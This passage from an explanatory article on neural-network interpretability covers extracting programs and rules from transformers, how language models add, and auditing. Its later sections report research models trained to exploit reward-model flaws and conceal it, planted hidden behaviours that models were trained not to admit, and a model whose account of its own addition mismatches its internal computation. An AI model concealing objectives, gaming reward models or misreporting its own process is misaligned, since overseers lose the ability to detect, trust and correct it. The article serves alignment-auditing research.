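3. Attend to the position whose "previous" is the same as the current token.
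4. Store the token at that position as "next".
5. Output "next", or the end marker if there is no next number.

Suppose the network has written 14 and 23 so far, so the current token is 23. The position whose "previous" is 23 holds a 6, so the program outputs 6. Extra settings for the separator make the program start with the first number. Researchers already knew this mechanism from language models as an *induction head*, but here the method found it automatically.

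An auditor can also use the program to predict which inputs may cause errors. In the list 14, 23, 6, 23, 9, both 6 and 9 come after a 23, so step 3 would split its attention between them. If the program describes the network correctly, the network should have difficulty with such lists, which an auditor can test.

Some of the programs clearly describe the network and not just the task. Huang and colleagues trained networks on strings of nested brackets, setting a different limit on nesting depth for each network. For a limit of four, the program compares the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. There is only one start marker, so its share serves as a unit for counting, and the program permits another opening bracket only if fewer than four are still open. The networks for limits of two and twelve give opening and closing brackets unequal attention, which complicates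 their programs and would not appear in a description of the task.

### Which networks gave short programs

Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They expected to find short programs only in networks that still worked on the longer inputs, because earlier theory had linked that ability to short RASP programs. Here are some of the results:

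| Task | Layers | Correct at lengths 101–150 | Short program found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 1 | 98.4% | yes |
| Sorting | 1 | 100% | yes |
| Copying without repeats | 2 | 99.1% | yes |
| Copying without repeats | 4 | 0% | no |
| Copying with repeats | 4 | 0% | no |
| Parity | 4 | 63.2% | no |
| Binary addition | 4 | 0% | no |

They trained networks on 11 tasks of this kind. On eight of them, at least one network handled long inputs, and the method found a short program for it. It found none for the other three. They also tried 17 formal languages, where the network has to predict which symbols may come next. Networks for 14 of these languages handled long inputs, and the method worked for nine of the 14 and none of the other three.

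Successful decompilation is linked to good performance on longer inputs, but less closely than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks per task from different random seeds. For one task, they decompiled two networks even though none of the ten worked well on long inputs. They could decompile only seven networks for another task, although all ten worked well on long inputs.

The test also favors networks that handle long inputs, because a program has to match the network at all lengths up to 150. A network that fails on long inputs may behave erratically on them, which a short program can't reproduce. Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were almost perfect on short inputs and failed on long ones. When they required a match only on short inputs, they could decompile three of the networks, but the other three still had no short program.

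A failure also does not prove that the network has no short program. The translation works only if a fixed linear formula can replace *layer normalization*, a step that rescales the activations differently for each input. Five language networks that worked on long inputs did not meet this requirement. One of them handled brackets nested up to three deep, yet the method succeeded for maximum depths of two, four and twelve. It would be odd if only depth three needed a long program, but this network may have solved it in a less tidy way.

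Huang and colleagues regard the failures as a finding about transformers, not a fault in the method. They are a bigger problem for an auditor, because the networks that break on unfamiliar inputs are the ones that most need explaining. The 90% threshold is also lenient for an audit. The copying network is right on 99.1% of the longest inputs, so a program that copied perfectly would pass easily on those inputs without reproducing any of the network's mistakes.

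They doubt that a whole language model could be a short RASP program, because its training data are too varied. But the model might contain short programs for single tasks, as induction heads suggest.

### A transformer built to be read

Developers could instead design the network so that extraction is easy. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Discrete Transformer. An ordinary transformer adds each new result to the same list of activations, where it can overlap with earlier ones, while the Discrete Transformer stores every result as a separate number. Each attention head copies one number from one position, and each small MLP normally combines only two numbers. The choices of which numbers and positions to use start out soft, so that ordinary training can adjust them, and gradually become all-or-nothing as training proceeds.

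To extract the code, Zhang and colleagues check whether each head either looks back a fixed number of steps or picks the largest or smallest recent value. For each MLP, they use *symbolic regression*, an automated search for a formula that fits its inputs and outputs. Then they work backwards from the output and assemble the pieces into a Python program.

One task is to report whether the last two bits contain an odd number of ones. The extracted code includes this line, where V0 is the current bit and V1 the previous one:

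$$V3 = (V1 - 0.41)\times(V0 - 0.41)\times 3.57 - 0.61$$

Few readers would recognize the task from that. After the output weights and some algebra, the whole program simplifies to

$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}$$

which is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1, and 0 otherwise.

The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. On the other four, they scored 99% on binary addition, 98% on balanced parentheses, 67% on a division task and 2% on a task about magnetic forces. They had small errors on five tasks with continuous values, such as the height of a falling object. Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules their formula language couldn't express, so these rates apply only to tasks that suit the language. The sequences were usually only ten steps long.

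The programs include full parity, which the ordinary transformers above failed on. The likely reason this network succeeds is that, on tasks that need a running state, it receives its own earlier answers as input. It then only has to combine its last answer with the next bit.

Zhang and colleagues also changed a network's mechanism without changing its task. The network usually finds the larger of two numbers by doing arithmetic in an MLP. When they removed the MLPs, the network learned to copy the larger number through attention, and the extracted program changed accordingly. A summary based only on inputs and outputs would have been the same in both cases.

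This approach can't help with an ordinary transformer that has already been trained, and it may also be hard to extend to language. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) uses an AI agent to write a transformer's weights directly instead of training it. The resulting models are exact on algorithmic tasks but cruder on language tasks. One model classifies text as positive or negative using a separate neuron for each of 1,515 word patterns, plus a layer that checks for earlier words like "not".

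### Rules for the attention heads of GPT-2

Researchers have so far tried to describe only parts of existing language models. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) write rules for the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each.

Some methods for recovering rules from a transformer first use a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) to get terms for what is inside the network, because its activations are distributed representations. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite the transformer's activations as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary. One feature might be active on words for vehicles. CLARION's rules have no terms for anything between the network's inputs and outputs, and SAE features could supply them.

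Friedman and colleagues use an attention head's weights to calculate which input features activate a given output feature of that head. An input feature's *value score* indicates whether attending to it raises or lowers the output feature's activation. An *attention score* measures how strongly one input feature, at an earlier position, draws attention when another is active at the current position. Different combinations of these scores give three kinds of rule.

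A **skip-gram rule** activates an output feature when one input appears earlier in the text and another appears at the current position. For example, one first-layer feature responds to "If" followed at some distance by "then". "If" has a value score of 0.139, and the pair has an attention score of 0.132. Both scores are positive, so the feature activates.

In an **absence rule**, something earlier in the text suppresses the feature. Another first-layer feature is active at the end of web addresses, where "com" follows the colon and slashes, unless "twitter" also appears. The slashes have a value score of 0.119 and "twitter" has a score of −0.007, so "twitter" hardly lowers the feature directly. It suppresses the feature mainly by drawing attention away from the slashes. For example, if the slashes get 80% of the attention, they contribute 0.8 × 0.119 ≈ 0.095. If "twitter" then takes 50 of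 those 80 percentage points, the total drops to 0.3 × 0.119 − 0.5 × 0.007 ≈ 0.032.

In a **counting rule**, the number of occurrences matters. One feature tends to be more active when the word "games" has appeared several times.

People usually interpret a feature by reading passages that activate it strongly. Those passages would contain web addresses, but they wouldn't show that "twitter" switches the feature off, because passages with "twitter" don't activate it. Deriving the rules from the weights can also reveal what switches a feature off.

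### How well the rules fit

The dictionary for the input has 24,576 features, so there are about 604 million possible pairs for each output feature. Friedman and colleagues use the scores to narrow these to 10,000, which they then rank. The more successful version ranks them by their effect on a small sample of text. The list predicts that the output feature is active if any of its rules applies.

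They tested 100 random features from each head. For each feature, they collected the 100 passages that activated it most and 100 random passages that didn't activate it (an appendix gives 150 of each). They kept some of these passages for testing. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. The fit was generally worse in higher layers, where features also needed more rules.

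This test is easier than an audit would be, as Friedman and colleagues partly acknowledge. It leaves out passages that activate a feature weakly, and random passages rarely resemble the ones that activate it, so the rules have few chances to produce false positives. If a rule list catches 90% of active cases and wrongly applies to 2% of inactive ones, about 98% of its positive predictions are correct in a balanced test. In ordinary text, if the feature is active at only one position in 1,000, about 4% of its positive predictions are correct.

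The skip-gram lists also omit absence rules, which are common. Over a quarter of first-layer features have one, and the share grows in higher layers. This estimate comes from a rough check of each feature's strongest pair, and elsewhere the paper gives a first-layer figure of over a third. Between 5% and 25% of passages that match a skip-gram rule also contain something that suppresses the feature. To test whether the suppression is real, Friedman and colleagues added the suppressing word to the start of passages that activated first-layer features. Activation fell, and it fell further as they added more copies.

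Even if the rules were perfect, there would be too many to read. Each of the 144 heads has a dictionary of 2,048 output features. At 100 rules per feature, the list could reach about 29 million rules, and it would still not cover the MLPs.

### Putting programs in place of heads

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) get much shorter descriptions by covering only where each head attends. They show a language model examples of a head's attention weights and ask it to write a Python function that predicts those weights from the text alone. Many of the programs are simple, such as "attend mostly to the first token". Writing 1,664 programs for four models, one per head, cost about $150.

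A program's score is its overlap with the head's real attention weights. This is the sum of the smaller of the predicted and real weights for each pair of positions, divided by the sum of the larger ones. If a head gives 80% of its attention to the first token and 20% to the second, and the program predicts 100% for the first, the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67%. The best program for each head had an average overlap of 69% in GPT-2 and 79% in Llama-3B, a larger model, although an appendix gives 61% for GPT-2. For almost 96% of GPT-2's heads, the language model had written the best program for a different head.

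A program can have high overlap and still miss a head's function. A head might attend to the first token by default nearly all the time, and to a person's name only in the few places where the name is needed. The program "attend to the first token" would then have very high overlap but miss the attention to names, which is the head's function.

Hayes and colleagues therefore replace a head's attention weights with the program's, run the rest of the network as usual, and measure its predictions. This is a stronger test than matching patterns because later layers use the program's output, so a mistake counts only as much as it harms the predictions. It also shows whether small errors in many heads add up.

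They measured the damage with *perplexity*, which reflects how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs, starting with the best matches, raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. Replacing only 5–10% of the heads with programs from the wrong category, such as a grammatical program for a head that attends to the first token, raised it by more than 1,000%.

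But replacing a head can also be harmless because the head wasn't doing much. Hayes and colleagues therefore compared replacing heads with programs to deleting the same heads. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deletion raised perplexity more than replacement at every level they tested, so the programs preserved something useful. In a third model, TinyLlama, there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. They think the first heads replaced were mostly *attention sinks*, which direct their attention to the first token and contribute little.

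On question-answering tests, the models did about as well with programs in 30–40% of their heads. I think Hayes and colleagues go too far in concluding from this that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do. In GPT-2, deleting the heads gave nearly the same results until about half were gone, and in TinyLlama until about a third were. Each test also had only 200 questions, so chance alone could shift a score by several points. The perplexity results are better evidence, though they come from the same collection of simple children's stories that the programs were based on.

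The program also replaces only part of the head: it sets where the head attends, while the original weights still determine what information the head passes on. Even a program that works as a substitute may compute its answer differently from the head, since some of the Python programs can call a ready-made grammar parser. An auditor learns what role the head's attention plays on the tested texts, which is useful, but not how the head computes where to attend.

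Friedman and colleagues check whether their rules predict a feature's activity, but they haven't tested whether GPT-2 still works when the rules replace its heads.

### Rules whose terms need explaining

In the first layer, each input corresponds to one token, so Friedman and colleagues can translate features into words like "If". In later layers, a rule might be that feature 45 activates when feature 877 follows feature 12,031. The auditor has to interpret all three features to understand the rule, and misinterpreting any of them makes the rule misleading.

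A feature can also look meaningful but explain little about the network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers fixed parts of an SAE at random values, or kept its directions close to random ones, and trained the rest. They tested how well a language model could predict a feature's activity from a short description. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90. Training mattered much more in another test, in which researchers changed a few features to control how GPT-2 completed a certain kind of sentence.

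SAEs also leave part of the activation unexplained. GPT-2 computes attention from the whole activation, so this remainder can affect where a head attends, but rules written in SAE features can't include it. Friedman and colleagues omit the remainder and say their analysis doesn't depend on it, which is true of their scores because they calculate them from pairs of features.

The usual measure, variance explained, makes what an SAE misses look tiny. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2 that explained 99.6% of the variance in its activations. However, 97% of that variance lies along a single direction, because a few activations are enormous. These often occur at the start of the text and have little connection to what it says. An SAE gets most of its score by reproducing that one direction. Nearly all of the missing 0.4% falls in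 the other 3%, so the unexplained share there is about 0.4/3, or 13%, close to the 14% they measured. Across the models they tested, this share ranged from 12% to 33%. The highest was for Qwen-2.5-7B, where an SAE explained 99.96% of all variance but missed a third of the variance outside the main direction.

These figures are only a guide to Friedman's rules, because those rules use a different SAE for GPT-2's input features. The figures also measure variance, not behavior. The survey describes an SAE that devoted 593 features to a high-variance direction, although changing that direction after the first token barely affected the model's output. Conversely, a planted behavior that rarely appears might account for almost none of the variance.

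The vocabulary also changes with the random seed. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in an SAE trained from another seed, whereas about 27 of 50 features picked at random would typically lack one. Two auditors using different seeds could therefore describe the same network in largely different terms.

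*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) is more reassuring. It finds that the features that change between runs have little effect on the reconstruction or the model's next-token predictions, and that the stable features account for most of both. The two results may be compatible. According to Delisle and Tan, several unstable features together rebuild the main direction, and their other parts cancel out. If just one is removed, the other parts no longer fully cancel, so that feature looks more important than it is.

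Their remedy is to remove the main direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raises the share of the top 50 features that recur in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The remainder shrinks much less, by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B (from 33% to roughly 22%) and by less than 5% in the other models tested. Across the whole dictionary, only 44% to 68% of features recur.

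Friedman and colleagues accept that SAE features may not be the best units for rules about attention. They suggest learning the features and rules together, with a preference for short rules. This could shorten the list of 29 million rules, but the SAE might do so by packing a complicated condition into a single feature, which would be harder for the auditor to interpret.

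## How language models add numbers and how they say they do it

A summary is easier to test on addition than on GPT-2's attention heads, because everyone knows the correct rule for addition. An auditor can compare a model's answers with the internal steps that produce them, and then with the model's account of what it did.

### Thousands of partial rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models had learned a general method for arithmetic or memorized the answers. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, using prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The numbers ran from 0 to 300 and every answer was a single token, so the models could not write out intermediate steps.

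To find the parts of a model that matter for arithmetic, the researchers used *activation patching*. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced the activity of one part with its activity on a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the output shifted towards the second answer. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 1.5% of the neurons there, perform most of this computation. Each of the four operations therefore uses about 3,200 neurons, with some overlap between operations.

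Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first number, or to a result with certain digits. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics". Each neuron gives many wrong answers a push as well, but the right answer gets the most pushes. Here is an invented version for 226 − 68, with only three neurons:

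| The neuron favors results that | 158 | 161 | 168 | 178 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lie between 150 and 180 | + | + | + | + |
| end in 8 | + | | + | + |
| leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 | + | + | | |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A program matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one pattern. The matching was fairly loose, since a pattern needed to fit only 60% of the prompts that most activated the neuron.

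The researchers then silenced neurons to test the labels. When they silenced every neuron with a given label, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that fit the label, and by less on other prompts. Accuracy fell much further when they silenced neurons from all the patterns that a prompt fits. In Pythia, silencing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

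This is good evidence that the neurons matter and that the labels help predict where they matter, but it doesn't show that the labels could replace the neurons. To test that, someone would have to turn the labels into a program and run it in place of the neurons, as Hayes and colleagues did with attention heads.

### 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They trained a second network to stand in for the model's MLPs, using 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons, and then followed the features that led to the answer.

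When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding a number near 57 feed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, and that feeds into a feature for sums near 92. The other path determines the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 feeds into one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and that feeds into a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the model answers 95.

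An experiment on a different text supports the last-digit path. The feature for 6 + 9 is also active when the model is about to write the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is the volume number plus 1959, which gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model wrote 1998, as expected if the feature sets the last digit.

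Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added 3, 5 and 1. But the trace for this conversation contained the same features as before. They attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, while training directly shaped the circuits it uses to add.

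The trace is stronger evidence that the model uses the two paths than that it doesn't carry. Lindsey and colleagues get a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even those accounts capture a small fraction of what the model does, so the model could be carrying in the part they miss.

An auditor who can't see inside the model could still test its explanation, because the two methods tend to produce different mistakes. The table shows the answers that result from forgetting a carry and from combining an exact last digit with a size estimate that is off by 6.

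| Sum | Correct | Carry forgotten | Estimate 6 too low | Estimate 6 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 | 95 | 85 | 85 | 105 |
| 31 + 52 | 83 | 83 | 73 | 93 |

An answer of 85 to the first sum fits both methods. The second sum has no carry, so forgetting one can't explain an error there. A model using the school method might also carry when it shouldn't and get an answer that is too high, so the auditor would need many wrong answers, including some that are too low on sums without a carry. A model that rarely makes mistakes might take a very long time to test this way.

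### The short summary and the long one

The shortest summary of Llama3-8B on these prompts is "it adds". The model correctly answers about 97% of the 90,601 possible additions of two numbers from 0 to 300, so this summary predicts its answer about 97% of the time and is wrong on all of the roughly 2,700 errors. Towell and Shavlik's rules for DNA had much the same weakness. The summary is false for GPT-J, which gets only 23% of additions right.

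The list of heuristics is much longer than the school method for addition, but it is closer to what the network does. The school method fits in a few lines, so addition doesn't require a long description, unlike parity when only plain if-then rules are allowed.

The labels alone predict the model's errors poorly. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more neurons whose labels matched the prompt, on average, but those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the correct answer. To predict an error, an auditor would have to run the network and measure how strongly each neuron responds to that prompt.

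The better summary depends on what the reader has to decide. Someone who wants to use the model for sums in the tested range mostly needs the short summary and its error rate. An auditor who must predict failures on unfamiliar inputs, or find out why a repair broke something else, needs a description of the mechanism.

*Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a tiny transformer that adds five-digit numbers but fails on cases such as 77778 + 22222, where a carry has to pass through four columns. With random digits, the last column produces a carry 45% of the time, and each of the other four adds up to 9 one time in ten, so the probability of such a sum is 0.45 × 0.1⁴, or about one in 22,000. A test on 1,000 random sums would probably not include such a sum, but an auditor who knew how the network handles carries would know to try one.

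Sometimes a short summary can predict the errors too. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, found one for Qwen3-4B, which they asked to add three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so at each digit it has to anticipate the carry from columns it hasn't reached yet. Let $r_1$ be the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ the sum in the column after that, and so on. Wen and colleagues define the *carry potential* as

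$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \dots$$

The true carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, $\Phi$ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1. The model behaves as if it added random noise to $\Phi$ before rounding, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. It should therefore make most of its mistakes when $\Phi$ is close to a whole number. The predicted error rate is practically zero at 1.51, about 2% at 0.90, and about 34% at 0.98.

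This formula fits the pattern of off-by-one errors well ($R^2$ = 0.80), although Wen and colleagues chose the noise level to fit those same errors. When they pushed the model's final-layer activity toward a higher or lower carry, the digit changed. Cases near a threshold needed a smaller push, as the formula implies. An auditor could write "it adds, but it misjudges carries when the columns to the right come close to a whole number", which is much more useful than "it adds" and almost as short.

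### Do newer models add this way?

The models that Nikankin and Lindsey's groups studied all date from 2024 or earlier, and later studies give a mixed picture.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that in three Llama-3 models, many of the same heuristic neurons handle a calculation whether it appears in symbols, Python code or a word problem. When a model solved an addition in code but not in symbols, copying these neurons' activity from the successful run corrected more than 97% of the failures. But in the largest model, only 54% of the shared addition neurons had exactly the same labels in all three formats, so a list of labels based on symbolic sums would partly misdescribe how the model handles word problems. All three models are base models, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so the study provides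 little evidence about newer systems.

Other researchers think there is a more compact description. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add them by rotation, like the hands of a clock. If a full turn stands for 10, then 36 is at 6/10 of a turn and 59 is at 9/10. Adding them gives one and a half turns, which ends at 5, the last digit of 95. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that Llama-3.1-8B has a general addition circuit of this kind, though it divides into parallel computations. The two views may be closer than they sound, because a neuron that responds to every number ending in 5 could be detecting one position on such a clock.

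*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily an auditor could wrongly confirm the carry in the model's explanation. The researchers looked in Llama-3.1-8B for a variable that records whether to carry. If one exists, replacing its value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Their search found a place where such swaps worked well, but the search had combined two unrelated directions in the network's activity: one that separates sums with a carry from sums without, and one that shifts the answer by 10. When they deleted both, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before.

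Sutter and colleagues note that networks can compensate for deleted parts, so this is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use these directions for addition. In another model, the same kind of search found a rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs, which no competent model of English follows. Changing the computation is still the right way to test mechanistic faithfulness, but passing one such test isn't enough to establish it.

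*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied a more recent model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, at several stages of its training. Simple classifiers could read the carry from the model's internal activity about equally well before and after reinforcement learning. Dalton also tried two methods of changing the carry. On 64 pairs of problems, the more successful method produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of cases after reinforcement learning and in 1.6% before it. The model may hold the carry without using it, or Dalton may have intervened in the wrong place.

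Training did change the written working. After reinforcement learning, the model was 6.2 percentage points more accurate when it wrote out its steps than when it gave only the answer. Earlier versions of the model also did better when Dalton gave them these steps to read instead of steps from earlier stages. Dalton then blocked attention to pairs of statements in which the model worked out a carry and then used it. This changed the digit in the corresponding column more often than blocking random pairs did, although it also disturbed other digits.

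So the role of "carry the 1" can depend on when the model writes it. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote it after the answer, too late to affect it. Olmo writes it before the answer, and later steps seem to depend on it. When a model reasons in writing, an auditor should treat the text as part of the computation, but not as a full record of it.

Naganna, Wen, Sutter and Dalton's main results all come from models with eight billion parameters or fewer, so they don't show how the largest current models add.

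### Two levels in CLARION, one network here

Like CLARION's explicit level, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it adds comes from a different learning process than the skill it seems to describe. The closest match is CLARION's independent rule learning, because the school method, like the sugar factory's equation, correctly describes the task but not necessarily the network.

RER is a worse match because its rules have at least some connection to the network through the Q-values, whereas nothing in the training that Lindsey and colleagues describe connects a model's explanation of addition to the circuits that do the adding.

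The comparison also fails because the two levels interact differently. CLARION's rules influence the agent's next action, whereas an explanation given after the answer can't change that answer. A language model also has no separate list of rules to inspect or switch off. It produces answers and explanations with the same weights, and its explanation may change with the wording of the question. But because the weights are shared, a language model could, in principle, learn to use its own internal activity when it explains itself, which RER can't do.

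### Training models to report on themselves

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses the term *privileged access* for the hypothesis that a model can learn to describe its own internal workings better than a method derived from another model can.

Transcripts alone can't show whether a model does this. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that an explanation is a separate computation, which may reconstruct a plausible story from the answer without using the process that produced the answer. If an explanation leaves out a known cause, the text looks the same whether the model ignored that cause while explaining or used it without naming it.

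There is some evidence that training helps models report accurately on themselves. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), researchers trained models on a decision task that gave them new preferences. With enough training, the models could report these preferences accurately without being trained to do so. Models that reported accurately also used more similar parts of the network for deciding and reporting. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that a model trained to explain its behavior can track later changes in that behavior, even when its training explanations stay the same. This is encouraging for an auditor because CLARION's rules can go out of date as the network changes.

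A model's report of a preference is easier to check than its report of how it adds, and may also be easier to learn. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) comes closer to the addition case by training models to report low-level signals, such as the activity of a single neuron. A model can guess this activity from the text, but guessing fails if the trainers change the activity and leave the text alone. Adding such changes during training improved the models' reports, especially on unfamiliar data. The improvement carried over to new positions in the text but not to neurons or layers left out of the training, so an auditor couldn't rely on these reports for parts of the network that nobody had already measured.

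## Planted behaviours that ordinary inputs do not reveal

Anyone can test a model's addition by giving it more sums. Behavior that depends on a rare trigger is much harder to find, and it may be what an auditor most wants to know about. Suppose the warehouse robot drives normally unless it sees a certain floor marking, which appears in one input in 100,000. If an auditor records the robot's actions on 100,000 independent inputs, the chance that none of them contains the marking is

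$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

Rules fitted to such a record will contain nothing about the marking, yet they can still have a fidelity of 99.999% over all inputs.

The auditor needs about 300,000 inputs for a 95% chance of seeing the marking once, but one sighting is rarely enough. Liu's program, for example, writes a rule only if the agent took the action at least 8 times in a cell. A 95% chance of 8 sightings takes about 1.3 million inputs, and the bins also have to separate the marking from other situations.

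The problem is worse because steps from the same episode are not independent. Liu's cart-pole logs have about 98,000 steps each, but those steps come from only 300 episodes. If a trigger is fixed for a whole episode, like the layout of a warehouse, and occurs in one episode in 100,000, there is a 99.7% chance that none of the 300 episodes contains it.

Thrun's interval proofs avoid sampling because they cover every input in a range, including triggers nobody has thought of. They are impractical for a language model, so an auditor has to search for the behaviour. Researchers measure how well such searches work by planting behaviours in models and asking other people, or AI agents, to find them.

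### Forty-seven habits with one cause

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) reports a well-known test of this kind, in which four teams were given a model with a hidden objective and not told what it was. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reuses the model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and describes its two stages of training. The first stage included documents about an invented research paper that lists 52 supposed flaws in *reward models*, which score a language model's answers during training. One such flaw is a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The second stage trained the model to exploit 47 of these flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

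*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The interpretability part of the audit used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) whose training data included the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes on this task depended crucially on access to the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

The habits appear often enough that anyone who asks for a few recipes will notice the added chocolate. Rule extraction could therefore produce 47 accurate rules, such as "if the user asks for a recipe, include chocolate". But the auditor would still lose the game, which requires finding what the habits have in common.

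The common cause also helps predict new behavior. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B and left five flaws out of the second stage. The model also learned to exploit those five, which a list of the habits it was trained on would miss.

In this replication, an SAE trained only on general data had one feature that activated wherever the model exploited a flaw, whether it was recommending a movie or adding needless decimal places. In the original Llama model, the same feature responds to chemistry terms and text about machine learning. An auditor would have had to work out why the feature mattered here, and the researchers don't know whether it would have helped a team win.

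People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues had AI agents play it instead in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). An agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data won 13% of the time. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. If runs were independent, a set of ten would have a 75% chance of at least one success, but someone would still have to pick out the right answer.

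The agents could win with an SAE trained on the target model's own data but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspect that SAEs may work here as a complicated way to search the training data.

### Success rates on 56 models

Testing on one model isn't enough to tell which audit methods work in general. AuditBench has 56 models, made by planting each of 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. Sheshadri and colleagues trained half the models on example conversations and half on documents describing the behavior. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to its planted behavior.

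The auditor is Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI agent that can chat with the target and usually has one extra tool. At the end it makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if any is right. The table gives average success rates for some of the tools. In the three most successful setups, another model writes many varied prompts for the target.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
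| Varied prompts: the target continues plain text | 58.0% |
| Varied prompts: the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Varied prompts: the target continues a reply that someone else began | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or change activations helped the agent with only some targets. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against admissions, they raised its average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

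The best tool also depends on the behavior. Some models criticize AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific laws. In one comparison, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 of 16 with SAEs, and 14 of 16 with activation oracles (models that answer questions about activations). Other models give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. No activation-based tool helped with these, but when the target wrote the user's messages itself, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This led the agent to the trigger in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Waiting for such a user in ordinary traffic could have taken a very long time.

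These success rates probably overstate the auditor's ability. It gets ten guesses, so nine can be wrong, and a common guess such as "it flatters people" may succeed without much evidence. The auditor also knows there is something to find, because every model has a planted behaviour. The results therefore can't show how often it would report a planted behaviour in a normal model.

None of these tools outputs explicit rules. They return conversations, lists of features or short descriptions, and the agent turns them into a guess. A good guess can read like a rule, such as "if the user works at Anthropic, give only positive feedback". But AuditBench scores the guess by comparing it with the planted behavior, not by measuring how often it predicts the model's answers. An auditor could measure its predictive accuracy fairly easily by writing new prompts with and without the trigger.

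### Putting activations into words

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about the instructions the other model had received, and in others it predicted the words just before or after the text the activations came from.

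One test of the oracles used models that give hints about a secret word but never write it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, even though their training included no activations from a model with a secret.

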